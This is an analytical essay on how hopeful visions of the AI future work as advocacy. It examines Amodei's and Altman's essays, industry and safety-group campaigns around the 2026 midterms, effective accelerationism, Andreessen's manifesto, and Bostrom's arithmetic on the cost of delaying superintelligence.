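Defenders of hopeful visions reply that people guard valuable things more carefully. Suppose someone thinks a good future is worth 100 and the risk of catastrophe is 20%. Work that halves the risk is then worth 10. If a vision convinces them that the future could be worth 200, the same work is worth 20. But if it also leads them to think the risk is only 5%, halving that risk is worth 5. So the reply succeeds only if the vision raises people's estimate of what is at stake by a larger factor than it lowers their estimate of the risk.

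A 2019 experiment suggests that describing a utopian future makes extinction seem worse. Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber asked people to compare a catastrophe that kills most of humanity with one that kills everyone. Only about a quarter thought the difference between these two was greater than the difference between the first catastrophe and none at all. When the researchers added that survivors would go on to a very long future, better than today in every way, about three-quarters thought so. But the researchers told participants that each outcome would happen, so the experiment couldn't show whether utopia also makes extinction seem less likely. It also measured moral judgements rather than effort to prevent extinction.

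The other reply concerns the motivation of people who already work on AI risk and have to think about disaster every day for years. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the most pessimistic writers on AI, argued in a series of essays published in 2008 and 2009 that if nobody can imagine a future where anyone would want to live, people may lose the motivation to work toward one. The essays are about what he calls fun theory, the study of what would make life worth living if people could change almost anything about themselves and the world, and whether they would eventually run out of enjoyable things to do.

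The reply is plausible, but its support is mostly personal testimony. Geiger and colleagues found a strong correlation between engagement and hope about one's own actions, which is consistent with the reply, but active people may be hopeful because they are active. Their review included only one study of committed climate activists and none of political leaders, so it can't show whether hope keeps people in a difficult job.

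Yudkowsky also anticipated the danger that Oettingen measured. He warned in "Seduced by Imagination", an essay from the same series, that very specific, pleasant scenarios can drain people's emotional energy and make their actual lives seem dull. He thought hopes for the far future should stay fairly vague, partly because nobody knows the details. Vague hopes would suit a tired safety researcher who needs a reason to continue, but someone drafting a law would need the details Yudkowsky wanted to leave out, especially those about obstacles.

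## When a vision of the future is advocacy

A vision that leaves out the obstacles can also be a sales pitch. Advocacy here means a vision that somebody presents in order to win support for a policy, a product or a company. Readers can rarely observe an author's purpose, but they can put four questions to the vision itself:

1. Who paid for it, and what do they gain if people believe it?
2. Does the author state the conditions for the good outcome?
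3. Do the costs appear, along with the people who lose?
4. Does the author present the future as inevitable?

The four tests mainly show how much a reader has to take on trust, and a vision can do badly on them without being advocacy. "Flying Cows" never explains how people overcame corporate control of AI, but its authors had only a day and apparently nothing to promote. An honest campaigner can also pass all four tests.

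### Amodei's "Machines of Loving Grace"

Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, which sells access to its Claude models. His October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* describes what could happen in the five to ten years after "powerful AI" arrives, if everything goes right. He uses the term to mean millions of copies of a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and can work alone for weeks. He thinks such AI could defeat most diseases, lift billions of people out of poverty and help renew democracy.

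Dario Amodei's essay "Machines of Loving Grace" describes AI that his own company, Anthropic, hopes to sell. He acknowledges this problem, writing that AI companies praising AI's benefits "can come off like propagandists" and that it's bad for the soul to spend too much time "talking your book", finance slang for promoting investments you own. This was one reason he had previously said little about the benefits.

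His candour is welcome, but admitting an interest doesn't remove it. In a 2005 experiment by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, people guessed how much money was in a jar of coins, with help from advisers who had seen it up close. Some advisers earned more the higher people guessed. When they had to disclose this incentive, they exaggerated more, and the guessers didn't discount their advice enough to make up for it.

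The essay is strongest on the conditions its vision depends on. Amodei lists what limits even a very intelligent system, such as missing data, human rules and the speed at which cells grow. He is more confident that AI can invent cures than that it can end poverty, and he sees no strong reason to expect it to favour democracy. Some of his figures are less convincing. His "dream scenario" for poor countries is growth of 20% a year, which he says would bring sub-Saharan Africa to China's present income per person in five to ten years. Starting from his figure of about $2,000, the region would reach $5,000 after five years and $12,400 after ten. China's income was about $13,000 when he wrote, so catching up would take about ten years. The region would also have to grow at twice the rate of the East Asian booms he cites as a precedent.

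Amodei also worries that poor countries will miss out, that people who refuse the new technology will fall behind, and that most human work will eventually have no economic value. He suggests a basic income as part of the answer to the last problem, but admits that nobody has yet described the economy that would follow well.

Amodei wants a coalition of democracies to secure the supply chain for AI, scale up quickly and block its adversaries' access to chips, while sharing the benefits with countries that support it. This is meant to put authoritarian governments at a disadvantage. His essay is therefore advocacy for a policy, whether or not it benefits Anthropic, whose business also involves scaling up quickly.

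In the essay, Amodei says the triumph of liberal democracy is "not guaranteed, perhaps not even likely", and that people will have to fight for it. But he also thinks market forces make the basic development of AI seem inevitable, unless the risks derail everything. On this view, readers can influence what AI does, but apparently not whether companies build it.

He has since returned to warnings, as the essay said he would. *Anthropic's warning to the world* (Axios, 2026) reports that he wrote a sequel in January 2026 to jar people and start a public debate about the risks, though he insisted he was still optimistic. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that he also gave $1 million to Public First, a network of political committees that wants tighter rules for AI. Anthropic kept building more powerful models during this time, and gave millions more to a related nonprofit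 on condition that none of the money went to elections.

### Altman's "The Gentle Singularity"

In June 2025 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, published an essay called *The Gentle Singularity* on his blog. The *singularity* usually means a time when AI improves so fast that nobody can predict what follows. The essay argues that this time has begun and will feel manageable to live through.

Altman's interest is as obvious as Amodei's, but he doesn't discuss it. Fasterplease, who shares his enthusiasm for growth, still called him "hardly a disinterested observer" in *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public*, and thought Altman meant his essay to persuade as well as inform.

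Altman says that with good governance, abundant intelligence and energy could in theory give people anything else, but he mentions this condition only in parentheses. He later proposes that developers first solve the alignment problem, so that AI systems reliably act on what people collectively want in the long term, and then make superintelligence cheap, widely available and "not too concentrated with any person, company, or country". He doesn't explain what should happen if companies can build superintelligence before anyone has solved alignment. This omission matters most to critics like thezvi, who says in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity* that things will go badly by default and that Altman is trying to convince readers otherwise.

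Altman mentions the main losers in only part of one sentence, where he says "whole classes of jobs" will disappear. In the rest of the sentence, he promises that the world will be getting rich so quickly that people can consider new policies, but he doesn't name any. Ars Technica's *What the heck is wrong with our AI overlords?* (2026) summarised the essay's thesis as "AI is all upside". That is too harsh, because Altman also warns that a small misalignment, multiplied by hundreds of millions of users, could do a great deal of harm.

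He gives exact figures for only one downside, the energy and water that ChatGPT uses. An average query takes about 0.34 watt-hours, or what an oven uses in just over a second. A billion queries a day would need about 14 megawatts on average. But that doesn't include training, and people who live near a data centre care about its total use. Companies are building data centres that need a gigawatt or more, about seventy times as much as those queries.

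Altman does worst on inevitability. He opens by saying that humanity is "past the event horizon", the boundary of a black hole from which nothing returns. He invites the world to discuss the "broad bounds" within which people should use AI, but not whether companies should build superintelligence. By July 2026 he was already looking past superintelligence, telling an interviewer that for the first time in more than a decade he had thought about what the next thing would be (Fortune, 2026).

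### Paid campaigns and the 2026 midterms

The largest organised effort to promote AI in American politics is Leading the Future, a super PAC, which can spend unlimited sums on elections but can't give money to candidates. It launched in August 2025 with about $100 million. In its launch statement, reprinted in Georgia CEO's *AI Industry Launches "Leading the Future" to Drive U.S. AI Leadership* (2025), the group promised to keep the United States the global leader in AI. It wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). The investors Marc Andreessen, who wrote a well-known accelerationist manifesto, and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna were also among the biggest donors.

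Its offshoot, Build American AI, promotes positive messages more directly. As a nonprofit it doesn't have to name its donors, though Transformer's *How to buy an AI 'grassroots' movement* traced $500,000 of its funding to Leading the Future. Its online ads asked people to give their contact details to help the American AI industry "beat China" and keep jobs at home. By February 2026 it had collected 500,000 names, according to Axios' *AI advocacy group touts 500,000 supporters* (2026). It called these people grassroots advocates, although giving an email address is weak evidence of enthusiasm.

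By late August the group had about $50 million and was starting a campaign for data centres in Kansas, Ohio and Wisconsin, according to *AI advocacy group launches data center push in battleground states* (Axios, 2026). *The propaganda campaign to convince you to love data centers* (Ecarma, 2026) quotes a post in which the group says "Data centers are not evil" and calls them providers of jobs and services.

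These messages fail the first three tests. Most of the donors are secret, and the post about data centres gives no conditions or costs. A short post has little room for them, but this one was meant to reassure voters who were particularly worried about costs. The appeal to beat China also comes close to claiming that the technology is inevitable, because it implies that people can choose only which country builds it.

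Some promotion was harder to recognise. Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?*, a November 2026 watchdog investigation, found that somebody had probably paid more than 80 influencers on X to share articles that mostly favoured the industry. Most of the posts carried no label. One post that was disclosed as an ad mentioned Build American AI, though that doesn't show who paid for the others.

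The industry's election spending achieved little. Stan reports that AI super PACs on both sides spent $79 million on 68 congressional seats. The biggest contest was a Democratic primary in New York in June. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who had co-written a state law on AI safety, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that Lasher later endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies.

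In November, two committees linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. Her opponent called her "Data Center Darline" and won. On the day she lost, voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures. Supporters of the campaign had already begun to back away. Hashim and Irwin report that Brockman withdrew a $25 million donation after OpenAI's staff objected, and in October Altman said AI money in politics clearly wasn't working.

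Positive messages may have an effect despite these results. Democrats won control of Congress, so many Republican candidates would have lost anyway. Sledge also calculated in late October that only 5% of the committees' direct spending had gone to contested general election races, so it could change few results. Counting wins would be just as misleading. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) found that Fairshake, the cryptocurrency committee that Leading the Future was modelled on, won all 74 races where its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. Only a trial that ran the data centre ads in randomly chosen towns would show whether they worked.

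### Predictions as a form of power

In *The Future Doesn't Get Predicted — It Gets Produced* (2026), the Oxford philosopher Carissa Véliz argues that many predictions about technology are "power plays in disguise". When an executive announces that a product will transform the world, people who believe it buy the product, invest in it or stop resisting it, which helps make the prediction true. Véliz therefore says that most predictions contain "veiled orders", and that believing them uncritically amounts to obeying in advance. She gives camera glasses as a counterexample, since companies have promoted them before and buyers have rejected them.

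She is right about promises that come true only if people believe them, but it's much harder to refuse an AI system that an employer, a hospital or a welfare office has adopted than to decline to buy glasses. Resisting predictions about such systems usually takes laws or collective bargaining.

In December 2025 James O'Sullivan had made a related complaint about technology's "prophets", who present superintelligence as inevitable. They are partly right. If one company stopped, its competitors would probably carry on, so superintelligence may well look inevitable to any single chief executive. But a government can bind all the companies in its country at once, and governments can make agreements with each other. Amodei's remark about market forces reasonably describes his own position, but it doesn't follow that voters are equally powerless.

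An obvious reply to both critics is that predictions of doom are advocacy too. Véliz agrees, and her article mainly criticizes gloomy predictions, including the claim that AI has more than a 10% chance of destroying humanity by 2030. She suggests that an executive might gain power by frightening people about the technology he is creating and promising to control it. A large company may also gain commercially from warnings that lead to strict rules, because a safety rule that costs $10 million a year could bankrupt a start-up but would hardly affect a company with $10 billion in revenue.

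Paid campaigns also promote warnings about AI. In July 2026, Public First Action began a $15 million project to win conservatives' support for AI safeguards (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project*). The four tests apply to warnings too. A warning should state what would have to go wrong, what people would give up under the proposed limits, and who would lose by them, such as patients waiting for a new drug.

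Not all warnings serve the person who gives them. Mudd discusses Jacob Coxon, who quit Anthropic in September 2026 and warned that many people building advanced AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone within a decade. A former employee may want attention, but he isn't selling the product. Unlike a sales promise, a warning of an AI catastrophe may also turn out false because enough people believed it and acted to prevent the catastrophe.

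There is nothing wrong with advocacy in itself. Bellamy wrote *Looking Backward* to win people over to an egalitarian society, and democracies need citizens who argue for the futures they want. Véliz herself advocates for a world with paper books, places without cameras and anonymous protest. Advocacy is objectionable when its backers hide who they are or what they want. By that standard, Amodei's signed essay is much better than an influencer's unlabelled post, even if both help an AI company.

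*Sam Altman's Personal Feelings About AI Are a Huge Distraction* (Aronoff, 2026) adds that technology executives benefit when the public discusses their opinions and character instead of regulation. That is a good reason to judge these essays by their content. Altman may believe everything in his essay, but the conditions it leaves out would still be missing.

### Nonprofits and the Future of Life Institute

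Nonprofits have no shareholders, but they do have donors and causes. The Future of Life Institute helps fund Existential Hope while campaigning for limits on AI. In March 2023 it published an open letter asking AI labs to pause training their most powerful systems for at least six months. In October 2025 it organised a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely.

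The tool AI scenario in AI Pathways suits this campaign because a ban on AGI seems to give up less if the future can be good without it. Aguirre, the institute's director, contributed to that scenario. Buterin, who contributed to the d/acc scenario, gave the institute cryptocurrency in 2021 worth about $665 million at the time. These ties don't mean that anyone told Petrini and Erkers what to write. But readers would want to know if Google had paid for a scenario in which Google's plans turned out well, and the same should apply here.

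On the other tests, AI Pathways does better than Altman's essay and about as well as Amodei's. Both of its scenarios include the conditions that would make them possible, and poverty and blackouts persist in 2035. Petrini and Erkers present their futures as options that people might choose, not as inevitable. The paper is weakest on the harm of doing without AGI, because people who would die waiting for slower cures are easy to overlook in a hopeful scenario.

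The institute publishes its grants, so it passes the first test for anyone who looks them up, but a student on Foresight's free course probably won't look. Foresight could fix this by adding a sentence to the course page and to each scenario, naming the funder and the policies it campaigns for.

The visions the institute pays for haven't always matched its campaigns. Its 2022 worldbuilding contest, held before the pause letter and the call for a ban, required entrants to imagine a good world in 2045 where AGI had existed for at least five years. If the institute still funded visions in which companies build superintelligence and it goes well, readers would have more reason to think it wants to explore good futures in general, not only those that support its case.

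## How accelerationists use positive visions

The Future of Life Institute funds descriptions of good futures, some of which support its case for limits on AI. Supporters of effective accelerationism, or e/acc, describe good futures to argue that companies should develop AI and other technology as fast as possible. The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* dates the movement's launch to May 2022, when someone calling himself Beff Jezos announced it on Twitter. The podcast Bankless identifies him as Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who founded the AI start-up Extropic.

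### The founders' argument from physics

Two months after the announcement, Beff set out the reasoning behind it in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*. He starts from dissipative adaptation, the physicist Jeremy England's idea that matter rearranges itself to draw more energy from its surroundings. Beff infers that the universe favours whatever captures the most usable energy and turns it into entropy, meaning energy too spread out to do work. Living things are good at this, and intelligence makes them better. In his view, companies and states are larger organisms that compete for resources. Capitalism moves resources to the most useful of them, so he counts it as a form of intelligence too. He wants people to speed this process up, which he calls following the "will of the universe".

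Beff's case against regulation comes from biology. According to Fisher's theorem, a population's average fitness improves faster when its members differ more. Beff argues that regulators reduce variety and rely on models far too simple for a chaotic economy, so he would let markets determine what a new technology is good for.

Even if the physics is right, it doesn't establish what people should want. One reader answered the notes with a story about a doctor who declines to treat a woman's cancer because the universe wills that her body feed younger living things. Thermodynamics also doesn't establish how fast a change should happen. A sheet of paper would release energy if it burned, but it can lie in a drawer for centuries.

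The biological argument works only while failures are survivable, because otherwise nobody is left to learn from them. Nielsen worries about what he calls recipes for ruin, cheap and simple methods that would let a small group do catastrophic damage. He thinks people will probably discover some eventually, and that superintelligence would make this happen sooner. If a million people could follow such a recipe, and each had a one-in-a-million chance of doing so in a given year, the chance that at least one would do so that year is about 63%. Under these conditions, more variety makes disaster more likely.

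Beff also says that e/acc has "no particular allegiance" to biological life. He expects intelligence to move into machines in order to spread to the stars. A participant in *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists*, a LessWrong discussion, points out that Beff isn't indifferent to whether anyone is there to enjoy that future. He predicts that conscious minds will outcompete unconscious "zombies". But if he is wrong, the process he wants to speed up could replace people with machines that feel nothing.

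### Andreessen's manifesto

*The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (Andreessen, 2023) gave the accelerationist movement a vision of the future that includes people. Marc Andreessen, an investor who later helped fund Leading the Future, imagines a population of 50 billion or more, with energy and intelligence so cheap that physical goods cost as little as pencils. He calls the combination of markets and technology the "techno-capital machine", a term he borrows from the philosopher Nick Land, and insists that it serves humanity.

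He writes that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" and calls deaths that AI could have prevented "a form of murder". As a full argument, this needs four premises:

1. Advanced AI would prevent deaths that nothing else could prevent as soon.
2. Slowing AI down would postpone this, so people would die who could have lived.
3. Building AI faster wouldn't endanger more lives than it saved.
4. Letting people die by delaying a technology is morally like killing them.

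If premise 1 is right, so is premise 2, and advocates of caution should admit this. But premise 1 doesn't support a claim about *any* deceleration, because a government could restrict autonomous agents without restricting AI for drug discovery. Premise 4 would imply that regulators who require clinical trials are murderers, since every trial delays a drug that may turn out to work.

Andreessen hardly argues for premise 3. He lists "existential risk", along with "sustainability" and "tech ethics", among the names of a sixty-year "demoralization campaign" against technology. Without premise 3, he has shown that delay leads to deaths, but not that moving faster would prevent more deaths than it causes.

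### What a year's delay costs

About 170,000 people die every day, according to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026). That is 62 million a year, or 0.76% of the 8.2 billion people alive. Suppose, generously, that advanced AI would either end all these deaths at once or kill everyone. A year's delay that lowered the risk of extinction from 10% to 9% would then be worthwhile, because it would save 82 million lives on average, while 62 million people would die during the delay. Lowering the risk only to 9.5% would save 41 million, which is too few to justify the delay.

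The answer changes if future generations count. Bostrom (2003) argued that for someone who wants as many good lives as possible, cutting existential risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of over 10 million years, because galaxies last for billions of years.

| Whose lives count | Effect of AI if it goes well | Cut in extinction risk that justifies a year's delay |
|---|---|---|
| People alive now | Ends all deaths | About 0.76 percentage points |
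| People alive now | Prevents a tenth of deaths | About 0.08 percentage points |
| Everyone who could ever live | Lets humanity settle space | Less than 0.0000001 percentage points |

Someone who gives weight to future generations can therefore favour speed only if delay barely improves safety or makes things worse. Delay could make things worse if careful companies stopped and careless ones overtook them.

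Bostrom's 2026 paper makes the strongest case for speed by considering only people alive today, as its subtitle, "Mundane Considerations for Existing People", indicates. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal disease. Without superintelligence, they have about 40 years left on average, and he assumes that with it they could stay as healthy as 20-year-olds and live another 1,400 years or so. If *x* is the chance that it kills everyone, building it now rather than never raises their life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, which holds for any risk below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

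Few people would accept a 90% chance of death for a 10% chance of living to 1,400, so Bostrom also considers versions where each extra year of life is worth less than the one before. The choice between building advanced AI now and never building it is also unrealistic, so he calculates how long to wait while safety research lowers the risk. If the risk falls by a tenth each year, the best wait is about eight months when the risk starts at 20% and more than nine years when it starts at 50%.

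These results depend heavily on a simplification in Bostrom's basic model, which gives everyone the same constant 1-in-40 chance of dying each year. That produces the right average remaining lifespan, 40 years, but only about 1 person in 130 actually dies each year, because most people are far from old age. If the model instead uses the actual death rate, and the rate rises slowly as people now alive grow older, the eight-month wait lengthens to roughly ten years. The case for hurrying is therefore weaker than in the basic model, even for someone who cares only about existing people.

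Under many sets of assumptions, Bostrom recommends reaching AGI quickly and then pausing before its full release, because researchers can learn most from the real system. This plan assumes that a company can hold such a system safely and will wait even if its rivals don't.

In *Full speed ahead!*, a 2026 response to the paper, Haggstrom calls it accelerationist and objects that it never mentions consent. He thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone builds superintelligence. Andreessen's comparison with murder also leaves out consent. A patient can agree to a dangerous operation, but a company building superintelligence would put everyone at risk, whether or not they had agreed.

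### Where existential hope and e/acc part

Supporters of existential hope and e/acc both expect enormous benefits from technology and dislike the culture of doom. They also share some heroes. Andreessen's list of "patron saints" includes Beff Jezos and Nick Land, but also Kevin Kelly and David Deutsch, who have both been guests on Foresight's podcast. Rudolf and Florence call e/acc's core message correct, because growth, innovation and energy matter a great deal and almost everyone undervalues them.

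Rudolf and Florence disagree with e/acc about whether people can choose the direction of innovation. Innovation has usually been good for people, but they complain that e/acc treats this as a law of nature and shows little curiosity about exceptions. They quote e/acc's figurehead as saying that nobody can stop the acceleration, so people might as well embrace it. In Polak's terms, this view is optimistic about the future but pessimistic about people's ability to influence it. Andreessen is less fatalistic and ends by quoting Deutsch, who says that the future is open and that everyone is responsible for it, though Andreessen urges readers only to build.

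They also disagree about risk. Rudolf and Florence compare AI to a nuclear power station, where operators try to keep the reaction from dying out or exploding and don't ask whether uranium is good or bad. An accelerationist who looks only at AI's benefits is like an operator who looks only at electricity sales and ignores the danger of an explosion.

The deepest disagreement is about the purpose of progress. Rudolf and Florence want progress to serve human well-being and accuse e/acc of worshipping a thermodynamic will instead. This fairly describes Beff's notes but not Andreessen's manifesto, which calls the techno-capital machine perhaps "the most pro-human thing there is". Rudolf and Florence's dispute with Andreessen is mostly over whether the machine could ever start to harm people.

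### Gebru and Torres's criticism of both camps

Some critics think these differences are minor. In a 2024 paper in First Monday, Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who founded the research institute DAIR, and Émile Torres, a philosopher and former longtermist, argue that the drive to build AGI grew out of a bundle of ideologies they call TESCREAL. The letters stand for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. They trace the bundle to the twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics movement and say that AI developers use words like "safety" and "benefiting humanity" to evade accountability while concentrating power. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* presents Torres's view that accelerationists and those who fear extinction have nearly identical visions of the future.

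Longtermist philosophers defined existential hope, and its supporters hope for longer lives and settlements in space, so it fits the TESCREAL description fairly well. Prospect reports that Andreessen has happily called himself a TESCREAList.

Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, partly agrees. Yudkowsky wants to stop AI research and Andreessen wants to speed it up, but both assume that human minds aren't unique, that the future will soon be very strange, and that our descendants should spread across the stars. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, both of whom a medieval peasant would see as believers in liberal democracy. But many people accept one of the seven ideas and reject others. Brennan also thinks the main disagreement between Torres and longtermists is factual, because someone who believes AI might kill everyone within thirty years will worry about it, whatever their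 philosophy.

People's policy positions are a better guide to where they stand than the ancestry of their ideas. Torres supports a moratorium on AI research, and so is much closer to Yudkowsky than to Andreessen on the most important decision. The eugenics charge is also a weak argument against any particular vision, because an idea's origins don't show whether it is true or what its present supporters would do. The criticism of power is stronger, because people who don't want AGI at all have little place in an argument about how fast to build it, and hopeful scenarios that assume AGI will be built leave them out too.

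Brennan complains that Torres's own vision of a good society is vague, because Torres talks of humility and harmony with nature but doesn't explain who would keep premature babies alive. Gebru and Torres do make one concrete proposal, that researchers work on well-defined tasks for which they can write safety procedures. This is close to tool AI, so Gebru and Torres, who criticize both camps, want technology rather similar to that in one of Foresight's scenarios.

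### Accelerationist writing in 2026

Pro-market accelerationism is still around. On January 1, 2026, Andreessen's firm reissued a 2023 podcast episode about his manifesto. Noys (2025), in *The Corpse of Accelerationism*, wrote that the movement he had named more than ten years earlier seemed to have disappeared, but he meant mainly its left-wing version, whose supporters hoped technology would move society beyond capitalism.

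A more recent example is *The death of humanity* (Messer, 2026), an October article in Fortune by the technology entrepreneur Stephen Messer. He says people are at the edge of the "most magical" stretch of history any generation has lived through, "if we do not screw it up". He relies on labour statistics, such as American unemployment staying between 4.3% and 4.5%, and barely mentions physics or the will of the universe. He also says that the people who used to predict mass job losses switched to predicting extinction in late 2023.

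The statistics are good evidence against the claim that AI has already destroyed work, but they have no bearing on what a much more powerful system might do. Messer also gets the history wrong, since Yudkowsky was writing about catastrophic AI in 2008. Messer's main charge is that most people who call AI dangerous need it to be dangerous because that makes them important. Even if true, this would explain why they speak up without showing that they are mistaken.

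### Whether anyone has co-opted a hopeful vision

Co-optation means using someone's idea for a purpose its author didn't intend, usually by leaving out the parts that get in the way. For example, an author with a hopeful vision of AI might write that it could cure most cancers if people first bring the risks under control. Someone else could then quote the cures without the condition as a reason to hurry, and anyone who brings the condition up again would be seen as a pessimist.

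In his manifesto, Andreessen treats the lives AI could save as a reason never to slow down, though he doesn't get there by misquoting a more careful author. He describes people who worry about AI as captives of "zombie ideas" whose fears are unwarranted. By September 2023, according to Studio Dirt, the labels in circulation for such people included "doomers", "decels" and "safetycels". Andreessen adds a condition, that AI can save lives "if we let it", but this makes caution the only thing that could go wrong.

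Conditions like Messer's are easily lost. The summary of his article that Fortune supplies to search engines leaves out the "if" and says that the most magical age in history "is actually arriving". However, the summary only shortens Messer's own words, and his condition was too vague to guide anybody.

Two other candidates don't fit either. Bostrom cites Amodei's "Machines of Loving Grace" on the cures superintelligence might bring, then argues for building it fairly soon. But he keeps the essay's condition and turns it into a probability, which is a legitimate way to use someone's vision. Technology billionaires' love of Iain M. Banks's socialist utopia looks more like co-optation. In *The Digital Tech Broligarchy’s Interest in Left-Wing Science Fiction*, Boucher and McAvan name Musk, Zuckerberg, Bezos and Altman as admirers, but they also think the novels themselves justify authoritarian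 methods. If so, the billionaires may not have had to leave anything out of Banks's vision.

The criticism that existential hope supplies e/acc with material is an inference, since no published case appears to show all the steps, or an accelerationist quoting Foresight's scenarios without their conditions. The inference is reasonable because each step has happened somewhere, and a few hopeful sentences are easier to share than a timeline with enabling conditions.

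### What an author can do

The simplest defence is to state the conditions, but people who quote a vision will leave out a warning in its last paragraph, and Messer's "if" was dropped even from the middle of a sentence. A condition is harder to remove when it is part of how the good outcome happens. If an author writes "By 2035, AI has cured most cancers" after a clause stating the condition, the sentence still reads as complete when someone cuts that clause. If the sentence is instead "By 2035, the hospitals' AI has passed the inspectors' third safety trial and is curing most cancers", readers at least learn that inspectors tested the AI.

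An author can also name what people in the good future decided not to build, as Aguirre does when he rules out full AGI. An accelerationist could still quote the cures, but anyone who looked up the source would find that Aguirre argues for the opposite policy. However, ruling out a technology makes the vision more openly political and may lose readers who would have liked a vaguer one.

Authors who favour caution should also describe the harm done by waiting. An author whose scenario includes two years of testing can acknowledge that an earlier release might have saved some of the people who died in those years, and explain which danger the tests removed. This answers Andreessen's best point in advance. It also makes the author think about how long a delay is justified, which a phrase like "if we manage the risks" does not.

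Nobody seems to have tested whether any of this works, though a test would be cheap. Researchers could give people different versions of the same scenario, ask them to summarise it in two sentences for a friend, and count how many summaries keep the condition.
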